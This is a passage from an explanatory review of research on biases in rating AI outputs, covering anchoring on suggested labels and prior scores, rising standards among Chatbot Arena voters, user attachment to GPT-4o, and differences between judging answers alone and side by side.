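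Wang and Pananjady's correction does this with noisy scores. In simulations and on crowd workers' ratings, it often ranked items more accurately than the raw scores did. They also extended the method to raters who already know roughly what to expect, since experienced raters have less to learn from the first few items. The basic model treats all earlier items alike, so it does not correct for any extra influence from the immediately preceding item.

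Putting answers in random order doesn't solve the problem for a single rater, because any one order still favors some answers. Developers can give each rater a different order and average the scores. They can also let raters revise early scores, which is easier with written answers than with skating routines. Wang and Pananjady point out that revising scores takes more effort and could tempt judges to mark down a favorite's rivals.

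Consecutive verdicts can be negatively correlated without a contrast effect. Wang and Pananjady describe research on court decisions and loan reviews in which people tended to decide the opposite of what they had just decided. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. A rater who has accepted five answers in a row may feel that a bad one is due before reading any of the sixth.

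A preceding question can also influence a verdict. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five layouts. People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, 33.5% when they answered the hate speech question for all their tweets before the offensive language question, and 31.8% when they answered the offensive language question first.

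Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout and tested all the classifiers on the same mixture of labels. For offensive language, average accuracy across the two classes ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% and was lowest for the one-screen layout. The layout therefore affected the trained model as well as the labels, although no layout provides a definitive standard for what counts as offensive.

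### Suggested labels and earlier scores

Developers often save time by asking people to check an AI's labels instead of writing their own, but reviewers may then anchor on the AI's suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell.

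Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the labeling rules. Everyone saw a suggestion, so Beck and colleagues could not measure how many mistakes people would have made without one, and the rules may simply have been hard to apply.

Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm views about AI, or may have checked each table afresh. Earlier items may also have mattered less because participants could compare each suggested number with the table, whereas someone rating a game of Pong has no such reference.

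Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the others did. They accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have changed their threshold for rejecting a suggestion, with little effect on how well they distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect, much as payment hadn't helped in the wheel of fortune experiment.

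People with negative views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, rejecting suggestions more readily would have improved accuracy somewhat, even without reading the tables any better. Their higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that they were more discerning.

Subjective tasks may leave more room for anchoring, because a reviewer has no reference answer to check against. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous labeling task. Specialists or people with a personal connection to the material might be more willing to disagree with the model.

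Other people's scores can have a similar influence. Kramer mentions research showing that sports judges conform when they learn their colleagues' scores. Conforming is sometimes reasonable, since an unsure rater can learn from a competent colleague. But shared suggestions can also inflate agreement, as Beck and colleagues note about pre-labeled data.

Researchers can separate the influence of an earlier score from any information it contains by choosing the score at random. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this with AI judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, though people may respond differently. They asked eight language models from 2024 and 2025 to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random "prior score" below 4.

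Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition than when they saw the text alone. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of passing scores fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The models' behavior did not always resemble human anchoring. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included a prior score. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference, whereas in the wheel of fortune experiment a higher number led to a higher estimate. GPT-4.1 may have lowered its score at any sign of an earlier failed attempt. On one summary, however, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27, which is closer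 to ordinary anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test prior scores above the pass mark, so the results don't show whether a high prior score would have raised the new one.

Earlier labels had a similar effect when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 222 messages that another model had labeled wrongly, GPT-4.1 was correct 21.6% of the time when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. On another 219 messages, adding a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

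Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict. With this warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. The warning did not help when the model scored a summary, and the average score still fell from 4.50 to 4.04 when the prompt included a prior score. They recommend leaving irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt wherever possible.

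## Familiarity with better models and rising standards

Users of almost every popular AI model have complained that it was getting worse. Sometimes they are right, because companies can update a model without changing its name. But an unchanged model may also disappoint someone who has become used to better ones.

### Two theories of how experience sets a standard

In Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge an item by its distance from a single reference level. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write this as

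J = k(S − A)

where J is the judgment, S is the quality of the item, A is the adaptation level, and k is a constant that fits the result to the rating scale. Suppose the tap answer is worth 4 on a rater's private scale. If the answers the rater has seen before average 3, it seems better than usual. If they average 5, it seems worse than usual.

Helson's average, the adaptation level, gives more weight to recent items. It also includes the background and older experiences, as *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* explains. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out that the spread of the earlier items does not affect this level, so a rater who has seen only middling answers should judge the tap answer the same way as one who has seen equal numbers of terrible and excellent ones.

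Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory does take the spread into account. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci describes a judgment as a compromise between the item's position on the range from the worst to the best item the person has in mind (R) and its rank among all those items (F).

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R = (S − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (rank from the bottom − 1) / (number of items − 1)

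The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 in the following example. The last column shows J converted to a score from 1 to 5.

| Quality of the answers the rater has in mind | Average | R of the tap answer (4) | F of the tap answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
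| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 5.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.1 |

Seeing one brilliant answer stretches the range and lowers the tap answer's score. The score drops just as much when a larger share of the answers are fairly good, because the tap answer then ranks lower among them. Someone who has used a stronger model for months has experienced both effects, so they give a 2 to an answer they would once have given a 3.

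In both theories, a better answer never gets a lower judgment than a worse one in the same context, so exposure changes calibration but not discrimination. But range-frequency theory implies that scores can still become less informative. An answer worth 5 scores 4.0 among the five answers in the top row, one point more than the tap answer, but 2.6 among the eight answers in the bottom row, only half a point more. If the form accepts only whole numbers, a rater may give two answers the same score while knowing which is better.

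Parducci tested the theory by letting two groups of people win small sums of money and rate each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). Wins averaged 14 cents in both groups. One group mostly won amounts near the top of a range from 1 to 21 cents, and its average rating was 4.5. The other mostly won amounts near the bottom of a range from 7 to 27 cents, and its average rating was 3.4. If people had compared each win only with the average, the two groups would have been equally satisfied.

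Parducci also calculated that if half of the 21-cent wins became 30-cent wins, the average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, even though people would win more money. By the same logic, an occasional superb answer could make a user less satisfied with a chatbot overall.

Tripp and Brown repeated the experiment with students and found a similar difference, 4.49 against 3.77. Range-frequency theory fitted 21 of the 37 students they analysed better, and a single reference level fitted the other 16 better.

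### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

To find out whether people's standards for AI have risen, researchers need many people to judge the same models over a long period without knowing which models they are judging. Chatbot Arena collected such judgments, although not for this purpose. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of its votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which both models were frozen, meaning that they did not change. Some were dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and others had publicly available weights. Chen and colleagues left out 23 model names that could refer to a changing model.

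The analysis tracked each pair of models separately over time, so that a rise in the share of "both are bad" votes could not be due to Arena showing weak pairs more often. Within the same pair, the share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall share was 17.1%.

Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and most pairs received votes for only a few months. The long-term rise is therefore calculated by linking many short, overlapping comparisons. Measured month by month, the share for the same pairs rose by 6.5 points between May and December 2023, and the total rise had reached 17.8 points by August 2024. That is an average rise of about 1.2 points a month, which is slower than the headline rate.

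Fourteen pairs of models received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, one from May to October 2023 and the other from February to August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every one of these pairs, and the average share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The fourteen included some of the strongest pairs available in 2023, such as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, as well as small open models.

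In 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of decisive votes, and its share showed no trend (0.00 points a month). The margin of error allows a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the 7.4 months of data, while the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by about 14 points.

Across all of Arena's battles, including those with new models, voters answered "both are bad" about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of battles) as in May 2023 (19.4%). Yet the models had improved so much that a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

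### The same voters, newcomers and other explanations

Verdicts could become harsher even if no voter's standards changed, for instance if sceptics replaced early enthusiasts. Chen and colleagues therefore used the anonymous identifiers in Arena's log to follow individual voters, and separately examined each identifier's first recorded vote. The table shows these results alongside their main checks on the questions, the models and the website.

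| Votes compared, always within the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | ± 0.35 |
| Same identifier, seen over at least a month | 1.90 | ± 0.25 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair again | 2.30 | ± 1.33 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | ± 0.25 |
| Adjusted for the type of question and conversation | 1.57 | ± 0.29 |
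| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 | ± 0.33 |
| Frequently repeated questions | 1.61 | ± 1.88 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | ± 0.39 |
| Models with public weights | 2.12 | ± 0.57 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | ± 0.31 |
| Between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | ± 0.94 |
| Between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 | ± 0.61 |

Votes under the same identifier became harsher over time, even when the same pair was judged more than a month apart. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. Someone casting a first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer judging the same pair in May 2023. Newcomers hadn't voted on Arena before, so they must have acquired this higher standard elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots or only by hearing how good AI had become.

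A frozen model can still behave differently if a company changes how the model is run, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Anyone can download models with public weights and run them unchanged, but Arena could still have altered their settings. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at models whose answers stayed stable in length, and found a smaller but clear rise. Major changes to the voting page didn't explain the rise either. Jumps around those changes averaged 1.6 points, up or down, about the same as around 36 comparison dates at least ten days from any major change.

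The possibility that questions became harder is more difficult to rule out. As people learn what AI can do, they may ask for more, and even voters whose standards hadn't changed would then reject more answers. Arena's log contains labels for features such as complexity and creativity, but not the questions themselves. All the measured features of the questions and conversations explained only about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Frequently repeated questions come closest to holding the task fixed, but the estimate for them is too uncertain to show a rise on its own.

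Chen and colleagues calculated how much unmeasured differences between questions would have to matter to explain the monthly rise, assuming that these differences distort the trend as strongly as the measured ones do. If all features of the questions explained 10% of the variation in votes, the monthly rise would shrink to 0.98 points. If they explained 23%, it would disappear. Harder questions may therefore account for part of the rise, but difficulty would need to matter far more than anything recorded in the log to account for all of it.

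### Removing the drift with frozen references

Chen and colleagues examined 18 frozen models on Arena that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. "Both are bad" votes became significantly more common for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked only its own model would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

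They then corrected each model's record using only pairs that did not include that model:

corrected verdicts = verdicts on the model's own pairs − change on all other frozen pairs in the same month

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of one model's battles in March and 21% in July. If the share on the other frozen pairs rose by 5 points over the same months, only 1 point of the model's 6-point rise could reflect a change in the model. With this correction, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

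The correction works because the drift was similar for all models, whatever its cause, so the correction can't show that voters' standards caused the drift. Harder questions or a redesigned page could also affect every model at once, and subtracting the other pairs would remove those effects too. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, a fixed set of questions with saved answers, which would also hold the task constant.

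They propose publishing the corrected figure alongside the original, rather than removing all drift. If people now need more from AI, a company should want to know that its model no longer satisfies them.

### Did better AI cause the change?

The votes show that people's judgments of the same models changed. It is less certain that exposure to better AI caused the change, because Arena did not record which other models its voters had used. The average quality of models on the site also rose almost in a straight line, with a 0.99 correlation between quality and time. Anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as media coverage of AI or people's skill at spotting its mistakes, would fit the votes just as well.

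If better models raise standards, people might judge outputs more harshly when an unusually good model arrives. The evidence from Arena is mixed. The share of "both are bad" votes fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared in May. The largest increase, 8.7 points in August 2024, coincided with both a new top model and a surge in visitors. Standards could still rise gradually, since most people would not try a new model on the day it reached Arena.

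Another weakness in the evidence on individual voters is that Arena identifies them by network address. Everyone in an office may share one identifier, while a person who votes at home and at work has two. Some of the apparent change within a voter may therefore come from different people using the same connection, and some apparent newcomers may have voted before. Shared connections are probably common among the most active 1% of identifiers, but excluding that 1% lowered the rise within identifiers only from 1.90 to 1.83 points a month.

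Voters' preference for the stronger model was stable mainly in 2024. During the first months of the record, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Voters may have become worse at telling models apart in 2023, or the fall may reflect the small number of early models and votes. The record therefore can't show that voters' ability to tell models apart stayed the same throughout.

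A more direct test would randomly assign people to use stronger or weaker AI for a while, then ask them all to judge the same saved answers. Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment, with a delayed follow-up to measure how long any effect lasts.

### Why one strong model left no trace

Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so whether the previous battle included a strong model is mostly random. Chen and colleagues used this to test whether seeing a strong model makes people judge the next pair more harshly. For each additional 100 rating points of the better model in the previous battle, the chance of a "both are bad" vote in the next battle fell by 0.11 percentage points. The margin of error excludes an increase of more than about 0.07 percentage points. When they compared votes only within the same identifier, verdicts were also slightly milder after a strong model.

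This seems to conflict with the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, in which people rated an Atari agent lower after watching a stronger one. Adaptation-level theory could reconcile the results. Most people in those experiments had probably never rated an Atari agent before, so a single example could shift their reference level a lot. If someone has seen one item of quality 4 and then sees one of quality 10, the average rises to 7. After a hundred items of quality 4, it rises only to 4.06. Helson's theory gives recent items extra weight, but an experienced chatbot user's reference level should still move less than a newcomer's.

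The tasks also differed. Participants in the Atari experiments watched the same game twice, whereas an Arena voter might ask for a poem and then for help with a spreadsheet. Having read an excellent poem is little help in judging spreadsheet advice. Arena also shows a second answer on the screen, which may affect the vote more than any earlier answer the voter remembers.

The Arena test could also have missed a small effect. A model's rating only roughly indicates the quality of the answer the voter saw, since strong models sometimes answer badly. The voter's previous battle could have taken place days earlier. The test also detects contrast only if it leads a voter to reject both answers, whereas a scale from 1 to 5 can register smaller changes. The result makes a sizeable after-effect on Arena unlikely, but raters who score similar answers one after another could still show one.

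### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one the team had taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but participants didn't know they would see it again.

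On a scale from 0 to 10, its average rating rose by 0.44 points. If anything, the researchers became more lenient, unlike Arena's voters, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.121). The changes in individual researchers' ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the study shows that repeated ratings vary a lot, but not that the researchers' shared standard changed. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

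Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings, then used it to choose the second round's AI ideas from the same pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one. When the team subtracted the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points (P = 0.611). They concluded that tuning to a single round of ratings had brought only a temporary improvement.

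That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the tuning may still have helped even though the apparent gain vanished after the correction. The correction follows the same logic as the one for Arena, but it relies on one idea per person instead of thousands of votes, and the change it subtracts may have been due to chance. The corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which would dilute any real improvement. For ideas that appeared in only one round, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it.

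If the rise in the repeated idea's rating was real, it may have come from contrast with the AI-generated ideas. The repeated idea was from a published paper, and the researchers rated such ideas much higher than the AI's, so reading more of the AI's ideas may have made it look better. But the quality of the ideas just before it in the same round did not predict its rating. The researchers may also have become more comfortable with the form or recognized the idea.

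### What experienced readers notice and reward

Exposure to AI might also change which qualities people reward. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. Zheng compared these with 81,850 AI reviews of papers from the same years, all generated in early 2025 by one family of models with a single prompt. The AI reviews therefore used the same standard for every year's papers. If they still favored a feature that human reviewers no longer rewarded, a change in the human reviewers was a more likely explanation than a change in the papers.

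Zheng measured how often each abstract used long words that were not technical terms. In 2018, abstracts one standard deviation above average on this measure received human scores 0.142 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for length and other features. By 2025 this advantage had disappeared (−0.015). In the AI reviewer's scores it hardly changed, from 0.080 in 2018 to 0.082 in 2025. Human reviewers still responded to writing style, giving higher scores to abstracts with varied sentence lengths. Forty random lists of words showed no comparable decline.

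This could be because reviewers changed how much weight they give to elaborate wording. Such wording once took effort, and reviewers may have stopped treating it as a good sign when a chatbot could produce it for anyone. But reviewers may never have cared about long words. If better researchers used to write more elaborately, scores based only on the research would still have correlated with long words, and that correlation would have broken once everyone could use a chatbot. An AI reviewer that responds more to wording would not show this break. The random lists don't rule out this explanation, because they were never linked to quality.

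The timing fits neither explanation perfectly. The human premium was already only 0.015 for the 2023 conference, though authors had written those papers before ChatGPT's release and reviewers had at most a couple of months' experience with it. Single-year figures are unreliable, however, since the premium was 0.018 in 2020 and 0.080 in 2022. Zheng's pooled figures are more reliable. Moving from a typical abstract to one at the 90th percentile for long words was worth 0.075 standard deviations in 2018–2020 and 0.002 in 2023–2025. The decline is well supported, but exposure to AI writing is only one possible cause.

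Authors also seem to have become more sensitive to AI style. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that some researchers may deliberately avoid words that readers associate with language models. They appear less aware of subtler habits, such as using "is" and "are" less often, and these continued to spread through abstracts.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell et al., 2025) provides better evidence that experience sharpens perception. Participants judged whether articles were written by a person or by GPT-4o. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled only 3.3% of the human ones as AI. Four people with little or no such experience identified 56.7% and mislabeled 52.5%. These rates give a d' of about 3.3 for the frequent users and about 0.1 for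 the others.

This is a difference in the ability to tell AI text from human text, because a lower threshold for calling something AI-written would have raised both percentages. But it comes from only nine people, and Russell and colleagues did not assign them to use AI, so careful readers may have been more likely to take up AI editing. Recognizing AI text is also a different skill from judging its quality. Someone who recognizes a chatbot's style might mark down a correct and useful answer because of that style.

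### Attachment to a familiar model

Familiarity can also make people prefer an older model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after users protested. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o had been available for 451 days when it was first removed, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The reaction was much faster than the drift on Arena. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after the launch of GPT-5 and found that changes within about nine days already resembled those over a longer period, with a correlation of 0.78.

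In this case the product really had changed, so the complaints are not evidence of a shift in standards. They do show that people can also compare a new model with the one it replaced. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the removal of GPT-4o, and 27% of them expressed some form of personal attachment to the model. Other users had spent months learning its quirks and building their work around its answers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) leans towards reading the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

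Both descriptions may be accurate, but for different users. Someone who has learned how to phrase requests for GPT-4o may at first get worse answers from an equally capable successor. It is then reasonable for them to prefer the old model, although a newcomer would not.

Blind tests can show how much of the preference remains when people don't know which model they are using. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 on personal topics, such as sensitive advice and venting. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties. If people had no preference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in eight, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference for GPT-4o.

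An anonymous developer built a public website where people can compare GPT-5 and GPT-4o blind. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* reports that a slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5. These users chose to take the test and share their results, so they may not be typical. People who used AI for emotional support or creative work often still favored GPT-4o.

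Both tests suggest that preferences between the two models were split much more evenly than the protests implied. That fits the idea that attachment to a known model, or to work built around it, drove part of the reaction. But the people who protested were not necessarily the people who took the tests, and a short conversation can't reproduce habits formed over a year of use. Neither test compared long-time GPT-4o users with people new to both models.

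Hiding the models' names may not remove the influence of familiarity. The website's developer instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, because people could otherwise tell them apart too easily. Surge AI's evaluators saw the models' usual styles, including GPT-4o's frequent use of emoji, so a regular user could have recognized GPT-4o and voted for it out of loyalty.

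## Judging one answer alone and judging two side by side

In the blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5, people compared the two models, but most chatbot users read one answer at a time. Psychologists call these situations joint evaluation and separate evaluation. People's preferences can reverse between them, so the answer raters choose from a pair might score lower than the other if each rater saw only one.

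### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger dictionary. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference between these last two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was highly significant.

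Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that people can judge some attributes only if they have something to compare them with. Students can easily tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its cover, while someone who sees both learns that one has twice as many entries.

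This would explain why a rater may not notice the missing step in the middling tap answer until they see a fuller one beside it. It is easy to tell whether a single answer is clearly written, but harder to tell whether it is complete, at least for someone who has never fixed a tap.

People may not need to see an alternative if they know what is normal. Hsee asked another 202 students how much they would pay for two CD changers. One had 0.003% distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had 0.01% distortion and held 20. Hsee told all of them that lower distortion means better sound, but told only some that distortion in most CD changers ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) give the average prices in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.

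| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the CD changers | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Students given the range offered more for the better-sounding CD changer whether they saw one or both, but without the range, the preference reversed between the two conditions. A scoring guide that describes typical good and bad answers might similarly help a rater who sees only one answer.

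Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Among students who knew only that higher scores were better, the average rating was 0.7 higher for an applicant with 1,400 points than for one with 1,100. The gap was 2.3 among students who knew the average score, and 5.3 among those who knew the best and worst scores instead.

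Knowing the range helped students distinguish weak applicants from strong ones. It lowered the ratings of weak applicants and raised those of strong ones, whereas a stricter standard would have lowered all the ratings. The task was unusually easy, though, because students saw the exact score. Someone who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may know how accurate a typical one is, but they don't see an accuracy score for a new one.

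Separate evaluation can also lead people to rate the worse of two options higher. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones, and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. A buyer can throw away the broken pieces and still have more than the smaller set offers. A long chatbot answer might contain everything in a shorter one, plus extra advice and a mistake. Whether it is better depends on whether the reader can recognize and ignore the mistake.

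### Differences that stand out only side by side

Comparison can also make a difference seem more important than it is. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The other students each considered only one of the figures.

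| People who bought the book | Happiness, all figures considered together | Happiness, one figure considered alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected to be much happier with 240 buyers than with 80. Among students who saw only one figure, the differences were small and not statistically significant. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias: people who compare options overestimate how much the difference would matter to someone who encounters only one.

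They expect the bias when options differ only in degree. It is less likely when one option is above a person's reference point and the other below it. For example, selling no books is plainly disappointing even to someone who hasn't considered another outcome.

The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the poetry result was replicated. The other experiment, in which people copied out 10 or 25 positive or negative words, did not consistently produce the predicted bias.

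Suppose raters compare two complete answers about how to fix a tap, one of which has a slightly warmer tone. They may choose the warmer one every time, even though a user who saw only one answer would fix the tap and be equally satisfied with either. A developer who relied on these choices could put a lot of effort into an improvement that users would never notice.

But a difference can matter even if the user doesn't notice it. Someone who reads only the middling answer may be happy with it until they remove the handle and water sprays out. Hsee and Zhang measured how people felt, which is a reasonable test for a book of poems. For practical advice, a developer also needs to know what happened when people followed it.

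Hsee and colleagues point out that most real situations lie somewhere between joint and separate evaluation, because people who judge one option at a time may still remember earlier ones.

### When scores and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of the two formats for chatbot answers. It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better answer or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and Bansal and colleagues combined three of their verdicts. They then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one people chose.

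Judging answers alone and judging them side by side gave different results for 59% of pairs. The paper's text reports 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, which did the same task, but its results table swaps the two figures.

Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Ties in the scores were common partly because about 80% of answers scored above 4, which left little room for their scores to differ. Bansal and colleagues may also have created some ties by rounding. When they measured agreement between workers, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number, which would turn 4.7 and 5.3 into a tie.

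The two groups would disagree somewhat even if they used the same format. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and agreement between scores and choices was about 63% by the same rule. The comparison is imperfect because a combined verdict should be more stable than one person's, but it suggests that ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the 59%.

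In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people score individual chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the two answers in each pair. Using the same people for both tasks removed one source of disagreement. The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs, with two annotators for each pair.

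| Comparison of scores with choices | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the two formats | Different people | The same people |
| Same result | 41% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 12% |

Outright reversals were about equally common in both studies. But even the 12% may include inconsistency unrelated to the format. The Duke researchers who rated the same research idea twice in the same format often changed their scores by several points. To separate this kind of inconsistency from the effect of the format, Dsouza and Kovatchev would have needed some annotators to repeat a task in the same format.

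Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons produce cleaner data, though many developers prefer them because they expect this. Two annotators agreed on the winner in 59% of pairs when they chose directly, and in 54% when the researchers derived the winner from their scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38. The annotators picked opposite winners slightly more often when they chose directly (19%, against 14%).

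Annotators disagreed strongly on mostly different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of a judgment depends more on the task than on the answers. However, each pair had only two annotators, so strong disagreement can arise by chance, and many of the pairs that caused it might have been different even if the task had stayed the same.

Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence that showing answers together changes how they are judged. They also collected scores for two answers seen together, using the same 1-to-7 scale as for answers seen alone. The preferences implied by the two sets of scores still differed in 58% of pairs, though this figure, too, includes ties and ordinary inconsistency.

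People may also have weighed the same qualities differently. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, workers who compared two answers found one dull and preferred the other, which was denser. Workers who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. But different people did the two tasks, and they may have disagreed about dense writing even if they had all judged the answers the same way.

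The evaluation format can also affect which reward model appears to improve answers more. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on scores raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 points with the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 with the one trained on choices.

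In each format, therefore, the reward model trained on the same kind of verdict did better. Its 0.7-point lead under separate scoring could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the choice-trained model's gains in the two formats is less likely to be. A developer who trained and tested with comparisons would have reported more than twice the improvement that separate scores showed.

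### Finding faults through comparison

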